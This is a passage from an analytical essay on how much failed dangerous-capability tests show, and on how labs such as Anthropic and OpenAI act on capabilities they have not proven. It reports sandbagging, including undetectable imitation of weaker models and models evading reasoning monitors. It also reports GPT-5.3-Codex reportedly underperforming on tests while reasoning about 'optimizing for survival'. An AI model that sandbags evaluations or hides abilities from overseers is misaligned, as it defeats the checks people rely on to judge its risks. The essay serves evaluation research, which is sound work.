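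Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is absent. Failure isn't proof, but in the running example fifty failures still reduce the credence from 30% to 10.7%. Failure provides no evidence only when a capable model is as likely to fail as an incapable one, which is the case when it imitates a weaker model perfectly.

### Why exact imitation leaves no trace

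Mahran (2026), in the October preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that tests don't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities because of limits on what the evaluator can notice. Barnett and Thiergart's reason is instead about how hard testers push the model.

The argument assumes that every agent, whether a model or an evaluator, sorts inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. The agent's reply depends only on which group the input is in. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can.

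In Mahran's example, the inputs are worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes twenty possible solutions. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sorts the twenty into ten pairs. It sends the examinee a solution and asks the examinee to return one that the evaluator can't distinguish from the original.

One examinee reads both the reasoning and the final answer. It can ignore the reasoning, work out which of the evaluator's ten groups the solution belongs to, and always reply with a valid solution that has the same final answer. A second examinee cannot follow reasoning at all and gives the same replies. The two match on all twenty inputs, so the evaluator cannot tell that the first understands more. But a third examinee, which misreads every 8 as a 3, must give the same reply whether it is shown an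 8 or a 3, so it fails in one of those cases.

To prove this in general, let *W*(*x*) be the information the weaker model extracts from an input *x*, and let *E* be the rule that turns this information into its reply, *E*(*W*(*x*)). Let *S*(*x*) be the information the stronger model extracts. If the stronger model distinguishes all the inputs that the weaker one does, some function *h* discards the extra detail, so that *h*(*S*(*x*)) = *W*(*x*). The stronger model can therefore reply *E*(*h*(*S*(*x*))), which matches the weaker model's reply to every input, so no evaluator can tell the two apart by their replies, whatever it asks. The weaker model cannot imitate the stronger one in the same way, because it gives the same reply to inputs it cannot distinguish, even when the stronger model replies to them differently.

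In the example, an evaluator who treats failures as signs of concealment therefore flags the honest examinee that misreads its 8s and never flags the one that hides its understanding. Mahran recommends testing any detector on honestly weak models, a control that would have revealed the auditors' mistake about Yew.

The theorem concerns a model's ability to tell inputs apart, not its ability to perform tasks. A program that copies out its input distinguishes every input from every other but may be able to do nothing else, and a model that can tell safe code from vulnerable code may be unable to write an attack. So the theorem doesn't show that any failing model has a hidden ability. It does show that a suitable rule for imitation exists, but not that a model can use it. To do so, the model must know how the weaker model behaves and be able to compute its replies.

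Mahran also assumes that the model carries no memory from one question to the next, that it either draws a distinction or doesn't, and that any randomness in its replies is part of the input. The theorem treats a retrained model as a different system, so it places no limit on what retraining can reveal. The paper is a preprint, which matters mainly for its account of how noise exposes sandbagging, because that account rests on idealised assumptions and leads to predictions that still need testing. A reader can check the theorem's central step in a few lines.

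A model that imitated a weaker one on every possible input would never use its hidden ability, so it would be no more dangerous than the weaker model until someone retrained it. The worrying model imitates the weaker one on every input the testers can produce but behaves differently on some other input, such as one containing a secret password or news of events after the test. Mahran's result also holds for a restricted set of inputs, so it covers this case.

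### What fifty failures would then be worth

If every capable model imitated a weaker one in this way, the miss rate would be 1, so a null result would leave the credence at the prior of 30%. Repeating the test wouldn't help, just as a fisherman whose net has holes ten centimetres wide learns nothing about small fish by casting it again.

Mahran's theorem shows that a capable model *could* imitate a weaker one undetectably. The miss rate depends on how many capable models *would*, so the theorem gives no reason to set it at 1. An evaluator who confuses "could" with "would" raises their credence from 10.7% to 30% without learning anything new about the model.

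There is also good evidence that not every capable model hides its ability. If they all did, no model would pass a dangerous-capability test, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, so it was evidently not hiding that ability. Some particular kind of model could still imitate a weaker one, but anyone who proposes this needs a reason to think the model under test is of that kind.

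The theorem does limit how much reassurance can come from searching transcripts for signs of sandbagging, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A perfect imitator would show no more signs than an honest model, so a search that finds none can lower *s* only by providing evidence against clumsy sandbagging.

### Where the prior comes from

With a miss rate of 1, the evaluator's credence after the test depends entirely on the prior, so a purist has to say what evidence supports the 30%. The obvious place to start is with related models. Suppose that six of 20 models with similar training have shown the capability. Laplace's rule gives 7/22, or about 32%. This treats the other 14 as incapable, but an evaluator who suspects the new model of imitation should wonder whether some of them are imitating weaker models too. If that suspicion raises the prior, the evaluator still has to account for the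 six when choosing the miss rate, because they are evidence that capable models often don't hide the capability.

Training compute and training data are useful evidence of a model's capabilities because the model had no control over them, and using them doesn't depend on its cooperation during a test. If a model was trained with more compute and more text about computer security than another model known to write working attacks, it can probably write them too. If the developer removed most of the virology from the training data, the prior for a biological capability should be lower.

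Trends across generations of models help too, and METR relied partly on them when Sol's cheating made its scores hard to use. Barnett and Thiergart warn against relying heavily on these trends. Developers often hope to see milder "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones, but both might appear together, and a research breakthrough could change the expected order. This should lower confidence in a forecast but doesn't justify raising the forecast itself, since a trend can also predict an ability that fails to arrive.

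Developers can also record how well a model predicts text during training, test versions saved along the way, and train probes to read its internal activity. According to Mahran, a probe that separates two inputs shows that the model represents the difference between them. Failure to separate them proves nothing unless the probe captures everything in the activity it reads. Even a positive result may not show that the model has the capability in question, since a model could tell vulnerable code from safe code without being able to attack it.

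Fear can raise an evaluator's prior, and this would have its greatest effect here. If the evaluator starts at 60% instead of 30%, they end at 29.6% with the ordinary miss rate of 28%, but stay at 60% with a miss rate of 1.

Suppose the 20 related models include five recent ones, four of which showed the capability. If the evaluator counts only those five, Laplace's rule gives 5/7, or 71%. They may be the better comparison if the new model closely resembles them. But if the evaluator chose them because the higher figure seemed safer, the argument has become Pascalian, even though the counts are accurate.

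Some effects of fear on an evaluation are harmless. An evaluator who is frightened of pathogens may spend a month examining what a model learned about virology, and a purist can't object if that work could have lowered the credence as easily as raised it. A purist should want someone to write down the choice of comparison class, and the reasons for it, before the test. It would be even better if that person didn't know which answer the evaluator fears.

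### Concluding that someone lacks an ability

A sceptic may object that, by this reasoning, we could never conclude that anyone lacks an ability, because they could be pretending. A colleague who says she doesn't speak Finnish might be fluent, and could easily be faking her blank look when someone speaks it to her.

We do conclude that she doesn't speak Finnish, because perfect pretence is possible but unlikely. Suppose 1% of people like her speak Finnish and one in a hundred of those would hide it. The formula then gives a credence of about 1 in 10,000 that she speaks it after the blank look. If she grew up in Helsinki and works as a spy, both figures are higher, and our conclusion should change.

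Ape language research has a similar case. Summerfield and colleagues recount how the psychologist Herb Terrace, who tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the recordings and found little evidence of grammar. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange. Nim was surely not concealing a grasp of syntax. He signed to get food and tickles, so he had every reason to sign well, and nothing suggests that he could have kept up such a pretence for years.

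The sceptic is right to demand evidence that a model has the motive and skill to imitate a weaker one perfectly before anyone takes that possibility seriously in a particular case. There is little evidence that ordinary models have the motive, so 1% to 10% is a more defensible range for *s* than 50%.

The evidence on skill is mixed. Some of it comes from education, where researchers want to test teaching materials on models that act as weak students. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports that a model asked to play such a student fills the gaps in the student's knowledge with its own and rarely makes the errors real students make. In *SWIM* (2026), Claude matched the overall rate of grammatical errors in weak students' essays, but its errors were mostly in spelling and capitalisation, and its sentences were much simpler than the students' own. A model the researchers trained for the task came closer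 to the students' syntax but made 84% fewer grammatical errors than real weak writers.

These results suggest that a model given only a prompt would be a poor imitator. They are weaker evidence about what training could achieve, as Cedar shows. *HACHIMI-II* also describes a system that predicts a particular student's next step instead of role-playing the student. That system reproduced real errors 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best alternative.

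Mahran also discusses an experiment in which Li and colleagues prompted models to sandbag while another model monitored their reasoning. Of the successful attempts, 2–6% got past the monitor when the models didn't know about it, and 16–36% did when they knew. For most models, trying to be covert also made the sandbagging less successful. The models showed some skill at concealment, but they were far from perfectly imitating a weaker model.

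### Evidence that isn't behaviour

The hypothesis of perfect imitation fits whatever answers the model gives, so a critic may instead complain that it is unfalsifiable. But a purist can also use the model's weights, internal activity and training history as evidence.

Retraining is the most practical source of such evidence. Suppose every capable model imitates a weaker one, and the testers have a training method that would expose nine in ten of them. They train a model that has already failed fifty times, and it fails again. Of the original thousand models, 30 capable ones and all 700 incapable ones would still fail after this training, so the credence that the model is capable falls from 30% to 4.1%. If the model succeeds, the training may have taught it the ability, though a single demonstration is unlikely to teach a model to break into networks from scratch.

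The developer's records may also matter. The hypothesis becomes much more likely if they show that someone trained the model on a weaker model's answers, and less likely if they show only ordinary training, which rewards correct answers.

Mahran adds that a model can hide less when the evaluator checks its answers against information the model cannot influence. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't provide such information, because the model also writes the explanation. An evaluator could use a system log that the model can't edit to detect a false report of its actions, but the log wouldn't reveal the deception if the model also acted as a weaker one would.

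A defender of the hypothesis can always add that the imitation survives retraining and leaves no sign in the model's internal activity or in any log. Each addition restricts the hypothesis to a rarer kind of model, so the hypothesis should get a lower prior. Anyone who makes all these additions and keeps their credence at 30% is no longer responding to evidence.

### Failures that show ability

Real imitators make mistakes, and these can be more revealing than a successful imitation. Mahran points out that no behaviour proves concealment by itself, because some honest system could in principle behave the same way. The evaluator therefore needs an assumption about how an honestly weak system behaves. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) supplies one, a mathematical model of an agent's choices, and uses it to build a statistical test for distinguishing sandbagging from incompetence.

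A model that doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice exam would be expected to score close to chance if the correct answers are in random positions. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, the questions had ten options, so chance was 10%. When the researcher told the small model Qwen-2.5-7B to choose the least likely answer, it got only 2.4% of the economics questions right, or about 4 out of 167. Someone guessing at random would do that badly about once in 7,000 exams.

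A tester who didn't know about the instruction would have to interpret this score alone. Suppose the tester's prior that the model knows the subject is 30%, and that only 1% of models that know it would produce such a score. This null result should still raise the tester's credence to about 97%, because models that don't know the subject would almost never produce it.

Sandbagging models may not score below chance, however. When models were told to underperform deliberately, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. A score far below chance is strong evidence of sandbagging, but the absence of one is hardly reassuring.

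Open-ended tasks have no comparable chance level, but a failed attempt can still reveal skill. If a model finds the flaw in a program and writes an attack that is correct except for one character, it has shown most of the skill the test was meant to measure, even though it scores zero.

The pattern of right and wrong answers can also help reveal sandbagging. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* checked whether a model's answers fitted the pattern expected at its overall level of ability. Selective sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on only part of a test, produced abnormal patterns. Uniform sandbagging mostly didn't. It did shift the model's estimated ability relative to its honest results, but testers have no honest results for a new model.

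*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* shows that an odd pattern of answers need not be evidence of ability. The study gave three small models 2,000 questions with ten options each, then moved the options to new positions and asked again. If a model recognised the right answers and avoided them, its choices should follow the content of the options to their new positions. Llama-3-8B, the only model that clearly complied with the instruction to underperform, chose E 51.2% of the time before the move and 49.9% after it. It scored 72.1% when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A.

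The result was less clear for individual questions. Llama chose the same letter both times on only 37.3% of them. The study had set 50% in advance as its standard for position-tracking, so the main test was inconclusive. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026), which compares artificially weakened models with a genuinely weak one, found that its method of lowering scores had also produced a preference for certain answer positions.

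A tester who gave Llama an exam on which most of the correct answers were A would have seen a score below chance and might have wrongly inferred that the model was avoiding correct answers. Shuffling the answers prevents that mistake. A preference for certain letters remains, but a model can have one without knowing any answers. The credence should stay at the prior if capable and incapable models are equally likely to show the preference, and drop below it if models that don't know the answers often fall back on a favourite letter. The answer-order study doesn't establish how often that happens, but in the earlier experiment Phi-3.5-mini chose J 18.8% of the time when answering honestly.

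## "Cannot rule out": how laboratories act on unproven capabilities

Developers have to decide how to handle a new model before anyone has established what it can do. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each put a model under stricter safeguards while admitting they had not shown that it needed them. These decisions conflict with the view that stakes should not change credence only if fear of a catastrophe made the companies more confident that the models were dangerous.

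### Claude Opus 4

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, more capable models need a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), with stronger protection against misuse and theft. ASL-3 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it must also apply the higher level if it has not yet determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weaker safeguards.

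In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without determining that the model required it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 at some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. It attributed the remaining doubt to the difficulty of testing models near the threshold, not to any sign that Opus 4 was holding back.

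Anthropic also had reasons that had nothing to do with Opus 4's abilities. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, to have them ready before it needed them and to get practice running them. These are good reasons to act, but they don't make Opus 4 any more likely to be able to help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model announced with Opus 4, under the less strict ASL-2 standard. It said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

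### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, below High but expected its models to cross the threshold soon. It also placed the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High.

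On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary thresholds", one each for hacking exercises, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the hacking exercises and only slightly better on the web flaws (90% against 87%), but it completed 12 of 15 network attacks, up from eight.

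OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and disrupt an attack. There was also evidence against the High label, as Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

Since a model must pass all three tests to trigger the safeguards, a failure is less reassuring than it would be with a single test. If a capable model has a 20% chance of missing each threshold, independently of the others, it will pass all three only 51% of the time (0.8³). With a 30% prior that the model is capable, and assuming incapable models never pass all three, the credence that it is capable after a failure is 17.3%, compared with 7.9% for a single test with the same miss rate. The real misses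 are probably not independent, and OpenAI's leadership also looked at other evidence. Even so, passing all three canary thresholds is a stronger reason to add safeguards than a failure is to leave them off.

Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and found that it sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when the prompt gave it no explicit goal. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This is closer to unprompted sandbagging than most of the experimental evidence. It is a reason to take *s*, the chance that a capable model holds back, seriously in tests of biological knowledge, but OpenAI reports no rate from which to estimate *s*. OpenAI based the cyber classification on the test results, not on this finding.

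### GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent.

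On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. It built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also set Astra to work on a hardened browser without giving it any ideas of their own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke in after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had tested lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to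 the official release.

In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, however, saw Astra defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The Critical label is well supported but open to dispute, because it is a matter of judgment whether this amounts to "many" critical systems.

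OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when its researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. This hardly affects the cyber label, because Astra did well on the cyber tests. It matters more for the levels that OpenAI says Astra has not reached, such as Critical in biology, where the argument depends on low test scores. OpenAI ran some of those tests on a version of Astra trained not to refuse, but a model that never refuses could still give a wrong answer on purpose. Because the researchers had told Astra to underperform, their finding that it could do so undetected doesn't help to estimate *s*.

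### A credence or a decision

Read literally, "cannot rule out" is a very weak statement. OpenAI could not strictly have ruled out High capability in GPT-5.2-Codex either, yet it placed that model below High. The phrase must therefore mean that the remaining probability is too large to ignore, and how large is too large depends on what would happen if the company were wrong. Because the phrase presents a decision as a belief, "we are treating this model as High" is more candid.

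"We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" is different because it is a claim about the model, and it could be false even if every precaution was sensible. But neither these Astra posts nor Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4 gives a probability, so readers can't tell how much of the caution came from the evidence and how much from the stakes.

This makes it easy to mistake a precaution for a finding. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, while the company wrote in its post that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Someone who read only Altman's statement would probably be more confident in the model's capability than OpenAI's testers were. Outsiders can treat the label as some evidence, since OpenAI applied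 it after seeing results that outsiders had not seen. But if the company would apply the same label at a credence of 10% as at 90%, the label can't justify a credence of 90%.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether a scientist can keep decisions and beliefs apart in this way. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Whether it is strong enough depends, he wrote, on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake" (quoted in Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025, *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*). For example, we should want more evidence before declaring a drug free of a lethal ingredient than before declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting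 a hypothesis inductive risk. Uygun Tunç and Tunç treat Rudner's argument as pragmatic encroachment applied to science.

Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply was essentially the purist's position. He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can assign probabilities and leave other people to decide what to do. A laboratory deciding whether to delay a release and a hospital deciding whether to replace its old computers might both use the same probability that a model can write working attacks. The two need different amounts of evidence, so no single threshold for accepting the hypothesis would suit both.

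Rudner anticipated this reply. He would say that announcing a probability of 10.7% means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports 10.7%, which also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. A purist can answer that having a credence is different from accepting a statement about it. A tester can be 10.7% confident that a model has a capability without concluding that 10.7% is exactly the right figure, and can report a range if the inputs are doubtful. The stakes may affect how long the tester keeps checking, but not whether the estimate goes up or down.

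Heather Douglas, who revived the debate in 2000, argued that value judgments enter before anyone calculates a probability. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to decide whether borderline growths on slides of rat livers counted as tumours before there were any data to analyse. Pathologists who were afraid of missing a carcinogen could lean towards "tumour" every time, and their fear would then affect the resulting probability.

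AI testers make similar choices. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests so that a model's reluctance to answer doesn't hide its ability. On one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63.33% correctly, and its score rose to 90% when refusals were included. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80%, so Astra exceeded it only because refusals counted as successes.

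Douglas's objection is stronger than Rudner's because it shows how the stakes can affect the numbers behind a credence. But a reader who knows how OpenAI counted the refusals can correct for that effect. Astra refused about 27% of the questions and got about 86% of the others right. The 86% is a better estimate of what it knows if the refused questions were no harder than the ones it attempted. OpenAI published both scores and describes the adjusted ones as a conservative upper bound. A purist can accept a cautious way of counting as long as nobody then treats the result as a best estimate.

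The correction works only for choices that readers know about, and an evaluation involves far more small choices than anyone reports. A purist has to admit that some fear or commercial hope will influence the results, but this is a reason to look for that influence rather than welcome it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that letting social values set standards of evidence invites wishful thinking. If a frightened evaluator may accept less evidence of danger, a developer with a product to sell can claim the same right to demand more.

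### When safeguards are worth their cost

The purist's division of labour is simple to state. Testers supply a credence, and whoever is responsible for the decision supplies the costs. Suppose safeguards cost *C* and would avert a loss *L* if the model has the capability. With a credence of *p*, they avert an expected loss of *pL*, so they are worth adopting when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

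If *C* is 1 and *L* is 20, the threshold is 5%. In the running example, the credence after fifty failures was 10.7%, so safeguards would avert an expected loss of 2.14, more than their cost of 1, and are worth having. Training the model before testing it lowered the credence to 2.5%, at which the same safeguards would avert an expected loss of only 0.5, less than they cost. The stakes set the 5% threshold but did not affect either credence.

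Someone who accepts the score-only reading has a credence of 0 after fifty failures, so they would never adopt safeguards at any finite stakes. If they still feel that caution is sensible, they can justify it only by raising their credence. This may be why purism can look reckless when people combine it with the score-only reading.

The formula assumes that the safeguards would avert the whole loss. If they would avert only half of it, the threshold doubles to 10%, which 10.7% barely exceeds. *L* should also allow for the possibility that nobody misuses a capable model. The rule fails if someone treats *L* as infinite, since any credence above zero would then justify any cost.

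In the real cases, caution was much more disruptive for Astra than for GPT-5.3-Codex. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent suspicious requests to a less capable model, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. For Astra, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and warned that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. Security teams often write a harmless demonstration of an attack to check that a flaw is real. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations, compared with 92% for vetted users of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. So *C* includes any break-ins that defenders without special access fail to prevent as a result. If the losses at stake were similar, it made sense to act on weaker evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex than for Astra, because the precautions were less disruptive.

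### Safety margins and double counting

A laboratory that doesn't want to state a credence can instead lower its threshold to allow for uncertainty. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its real ability corresponds to a score of 60 on some test, and better elicitation has raised past scores by up to 15 points. The laboratory can apply safeguards to any model that scores 45 or more, which leaves a safety margin of 15 points. Anthropic's requirement that a model be "sufficiently far below" the threshold has the same purpose, and OpenAI's canary thresholds also trigger safeguards before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

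One advantage of margins over credences is that a laboratory can set a margin before it knows which models will cross the line, so fear or commercial pressure is less likely to influence the result later.

But margins also make it easy to count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the threshold for safeguards is 60, and the alarm level is set 15 points lower, at 45, to allow for the elicitation gap. A model scores 40. If an evaluator adds 15 points for the same gap and compares the resulting 55 with 45, the model seems to need safeguards, but only because the gap has been counted twice. The right comparison is either 40 with 45 or 55 with 60, and the model is below the line in both.

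The same mistake is possible with probabilities. The 2.5% credence already allows for a 1% chance that a capable model sandbags and a 5% chance that ordinary elicitation fails. If the developer then lowers its action threshold from 5% to 2% because "the tests might have missed something", it will pay for safeguards because of a doubt it had already counted. Likewise, OpenAI's adjusted biology score already allows for refusals, so refusals would be a bad reason to lower the 80% threshold as well. This could happen in a large company without anyone being careless. A tester might round an estimate up, a manager might add a margin and the board might ask for extra caution, without any of them knowing what the others had allowed for.

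A margin on top of a cautious credence might allow for things that a credence about what the model can do today doesn't cover, such as better tools that appear after release or the months it takes to build safeguards. In those cases, the margin isn't double counting. Developers can avoid double counting by writing down what each margin is for.

### Were the precautions needed?

OpenAI's classification of Astra on 1 September is consistent with the precaution it took on 7 August. This is only weak evidence that laboratories take precautions at the right times, because it is one case and the same company made both judgments.

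A laboratory that takes precautions whenever its credence exceeds 5% should expect many of them to prove unnecessary. If it is well calibrated, the things it considers 10% likely will happen about 10% of the time, so about nine in ten of the precautions it takes at that credence should prove unnecessary. If every precaution turned out to be necessary, the laboratory would probably be waiting too long or understating its credences.

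None of these documents reports a precaution that the developer later found to be unnecessary. The precautions for GPT-5.3-Codex may have been. The model solved no challenges on CyScenarioBench, where Sol later solved six of ten and Astra nine, so it may have lacked the skill to plan long attacks. However, a model can also count as High if it can automate finding and exploiting serious flaws, and CyScenarioBench is a poor guide to that ability.

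The closest case to an unnecessary precaution is in biology, where OpenAI treats Astra as High only as a precaution. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests, but two of those may now be too easy to be informative. The company says its conclusion may change after studies of how much its models help people in a real laboratory. If the studies show that the models give novices little help, the precaution will have been unnecessary, but it would still have been the right decision if the credence exceeded *C*/*L* at the time.

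Laboratories have probably taken more unnecessary precautions than anyone has reported. Once a developer has built safeguards that its next model will need anyway, it has little reason to spend money showing that the last model was harmless. Safeguards that work also prevent the misuse that might have revealed what the model could do. Laboratories could keep a more useful record by stating their credence that a model has the capability when they take a precaution, then testing the same model again later with better tools. OpenAI, for instance, could run GPT-5.3-Codex on the tests it has since built for Astra.

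## The same test result with harmless and catastrophic stakes

When a laboratory treats an unproven model as dangerous, outsiders can rarely tell how much of its caution comes from evidence and how much from fear. A thought experiment can keep the evidence fixed and change only the stakes.

Testers give a model fifty open-ended tasks that require expert play in an obscure board game, and fifty that require a cyberattack capable of shutting down a national power grid. The model fails all hundred. Before the test, the testers were 30% confident that it had each skill. For both skills, ordinary elicitation fails on 20% of capable models that aren't holding back. A wrong conclusion about the game would lose someone a friendly match, while a wrong conclusion about the attack could kill thousands of people. Should the testers be more confident that the model has a hidden ability to attack power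 grids than that it has a hidden ability to play the game?

If the chance of holding back, *s*, is the same in both tests, the formula gives the same credence for both skills, 7.9% if *s* is 0 and 10.7% if *s* is 10%. Many people would still feel less sure about the attack, and philosophers disagree about how much weight that feeling should get.

### The argument for equal credences

Schroeder (2017), in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, thinks that stakes can affect what it is rational to believe outright, but not how confident it is rational to be. One of his reasons is that stakes already affect the decision. Someone who multiplies credences by losses becomes more cautious when an error would do more harm, without becoming more confident that the error has happened. In the laboratories' case, a larger loss *L* lowers the threshold *C*/*L* for adding safeguards. If it also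 raised the credence, the same loss would be counted twice.

His other reason is a Dutch book argument, which tries to show that a way of forming credences is irrational because it would lead someone to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an evaluator's credences change with the stakes. On Monday the model is on an isolated computer, and she is 10% confident that it can carry out the attack, so she pays $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if it can't. On Tuesday her company decides to connect the model to the internet. Her confidence rises to 20%, though she has learned nothing new about the model's abilities, and she pays $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if it can carry out the attack. She has spent $110 on two tickets, and exactly one will pay $100, so she loses $10 whether or not the model can carry out the attack.

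Schroeder adds that a reflective person would foresee this. On Monday the evaluator can already predict that she will think 20% reasonable the next day, so it is hard to see how she can coherently hold to 10% until then.

A defender of stakes-sensitive credence can reply that nobody sells such tickets. Gao, in *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?*, points out that a bookmaker would have to know the evaluator's credences before and after the change, and that most people would refuse such strange bets. She also observes that people's confidence does vary with the stakes, yet they rarely lose much money this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the basic argument leaves open what kind of problem the prospect of a sure loss is supposed to be.

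But the purist can make this complaint without a betting argument. The evaluator gives two different answers to the same question about an unchanged model, on unchanged evidence, and she can't point to anything the earlier answer overlooked.

*Upping the Stakes and the Preface Paradox* offers a more technical reply, which replaces a single credence with two prices at each size of bet, the most a person would pay for the bet and the least they would sell it for. The gap between the prices widens when the evidence is thin compared with the stake. Suppose the evaluator's range for the model being able to carry out the attack is 8% to 12% on Monday and 5% to 20% on Tuesday. On Monday she would pay up to $88 for a ticket that pays out if the model can't carry out the attack, but on Tuesday she would pay at most $5 for a ticket that pays out if it can. She would spend at most $93 and be certain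 to collect $100, so the trap no longer works. This is a good answer to the betting objection, but it gives little support for a higher credence in the attack, because the range has widened in both directions.

### Believing less without being less confident

Perhaps the stakes change something other than the credence. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) describe Sarah, whose friend has told her that the sandwich on the right of the fridge is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. Sarah happily gives the one on the right to a guest with no allergies. When the guest is her nephew, whom peanuts could kill, she gives him tuna instead, although her evidence about the sandwiches is the same.

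Ross and Schroeder argue that nobody has time to consider every possibility, so people need automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain claims as true when they reason. On their account, believing something outright means having such a disposition, which a sufficiently obvious risk can override. Sarah can therefore stop relying on Hannah's word without thinking Hannah any less likely to be right.

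If the testers are 92.1% confident that the model lacks each skill, they can treat it as a weak player when they draw up a board-game tournament. When they plan its release, they should account for the 7.9% chance that they are wrong. This difference in how they act explains most of the feeling that the two failures differ, even though their credence is the same in both cases.

In *Credal Pragmatism*, Gao objects that people don't talk this way. It would sound odd for Sarah to say that she was exactly as confident as before but no longer believed it, and much more natural for her to say that she had become less confident. But the oddness seems to fade once someone has a number in mind. A tester can naturally say, "I still think it's about one in thirteen, but I'm not going to plan on it."

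Letting stakes govern outright belief also has problems. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, report that most encroachers want to count the consequences of missing a train but exclude bribes, threats and Pascal's promise of eternal salvation. They add that it is hard to find a principle that separates these cases. The same difficulty would arise in a laboratory. If a feared catastrophe can raise the standard of evidence for believing that a model is harmless, a developer will want to know why billions in lost revenue cannot lower it.

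Quanbeck and Worsnip suggest using practical considerations only to choose among attitudes that the evidence permits. If the fifty failures permit either believing that the model can't attack the grid or suspending judgement, the stakes are a good reason to suspend judgement. Someone could try to extend this to credences. With *s* between 1% and 10%, the credence in the running example lies between 8.2% and 10.7%, and a worried tester might pick the top of the range. The evidence would still limit how much fear could raise the credence, but anyone who read only the 10.7% couldn't tell that fear had affected it, so the tester would do better to report the range.

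### Gao's case for credences that move

In *Credal Pragmatism*, Gao argues that people's credences, as well as their beliefs, vary with practical pressures. Her main evidence is a 1987 experiment by Mayseless and Kruglanski, who flashed digits on a screen too briefly to read easily. Participants could look as often as they liked, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each viewing. The researchers told one group that people who form clear-cut opinions tend to be highly intelligent. They offered another group an attractive reward, but only for identifying all twelve digits correctly.

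| Group | Initial confidence | Viewings | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
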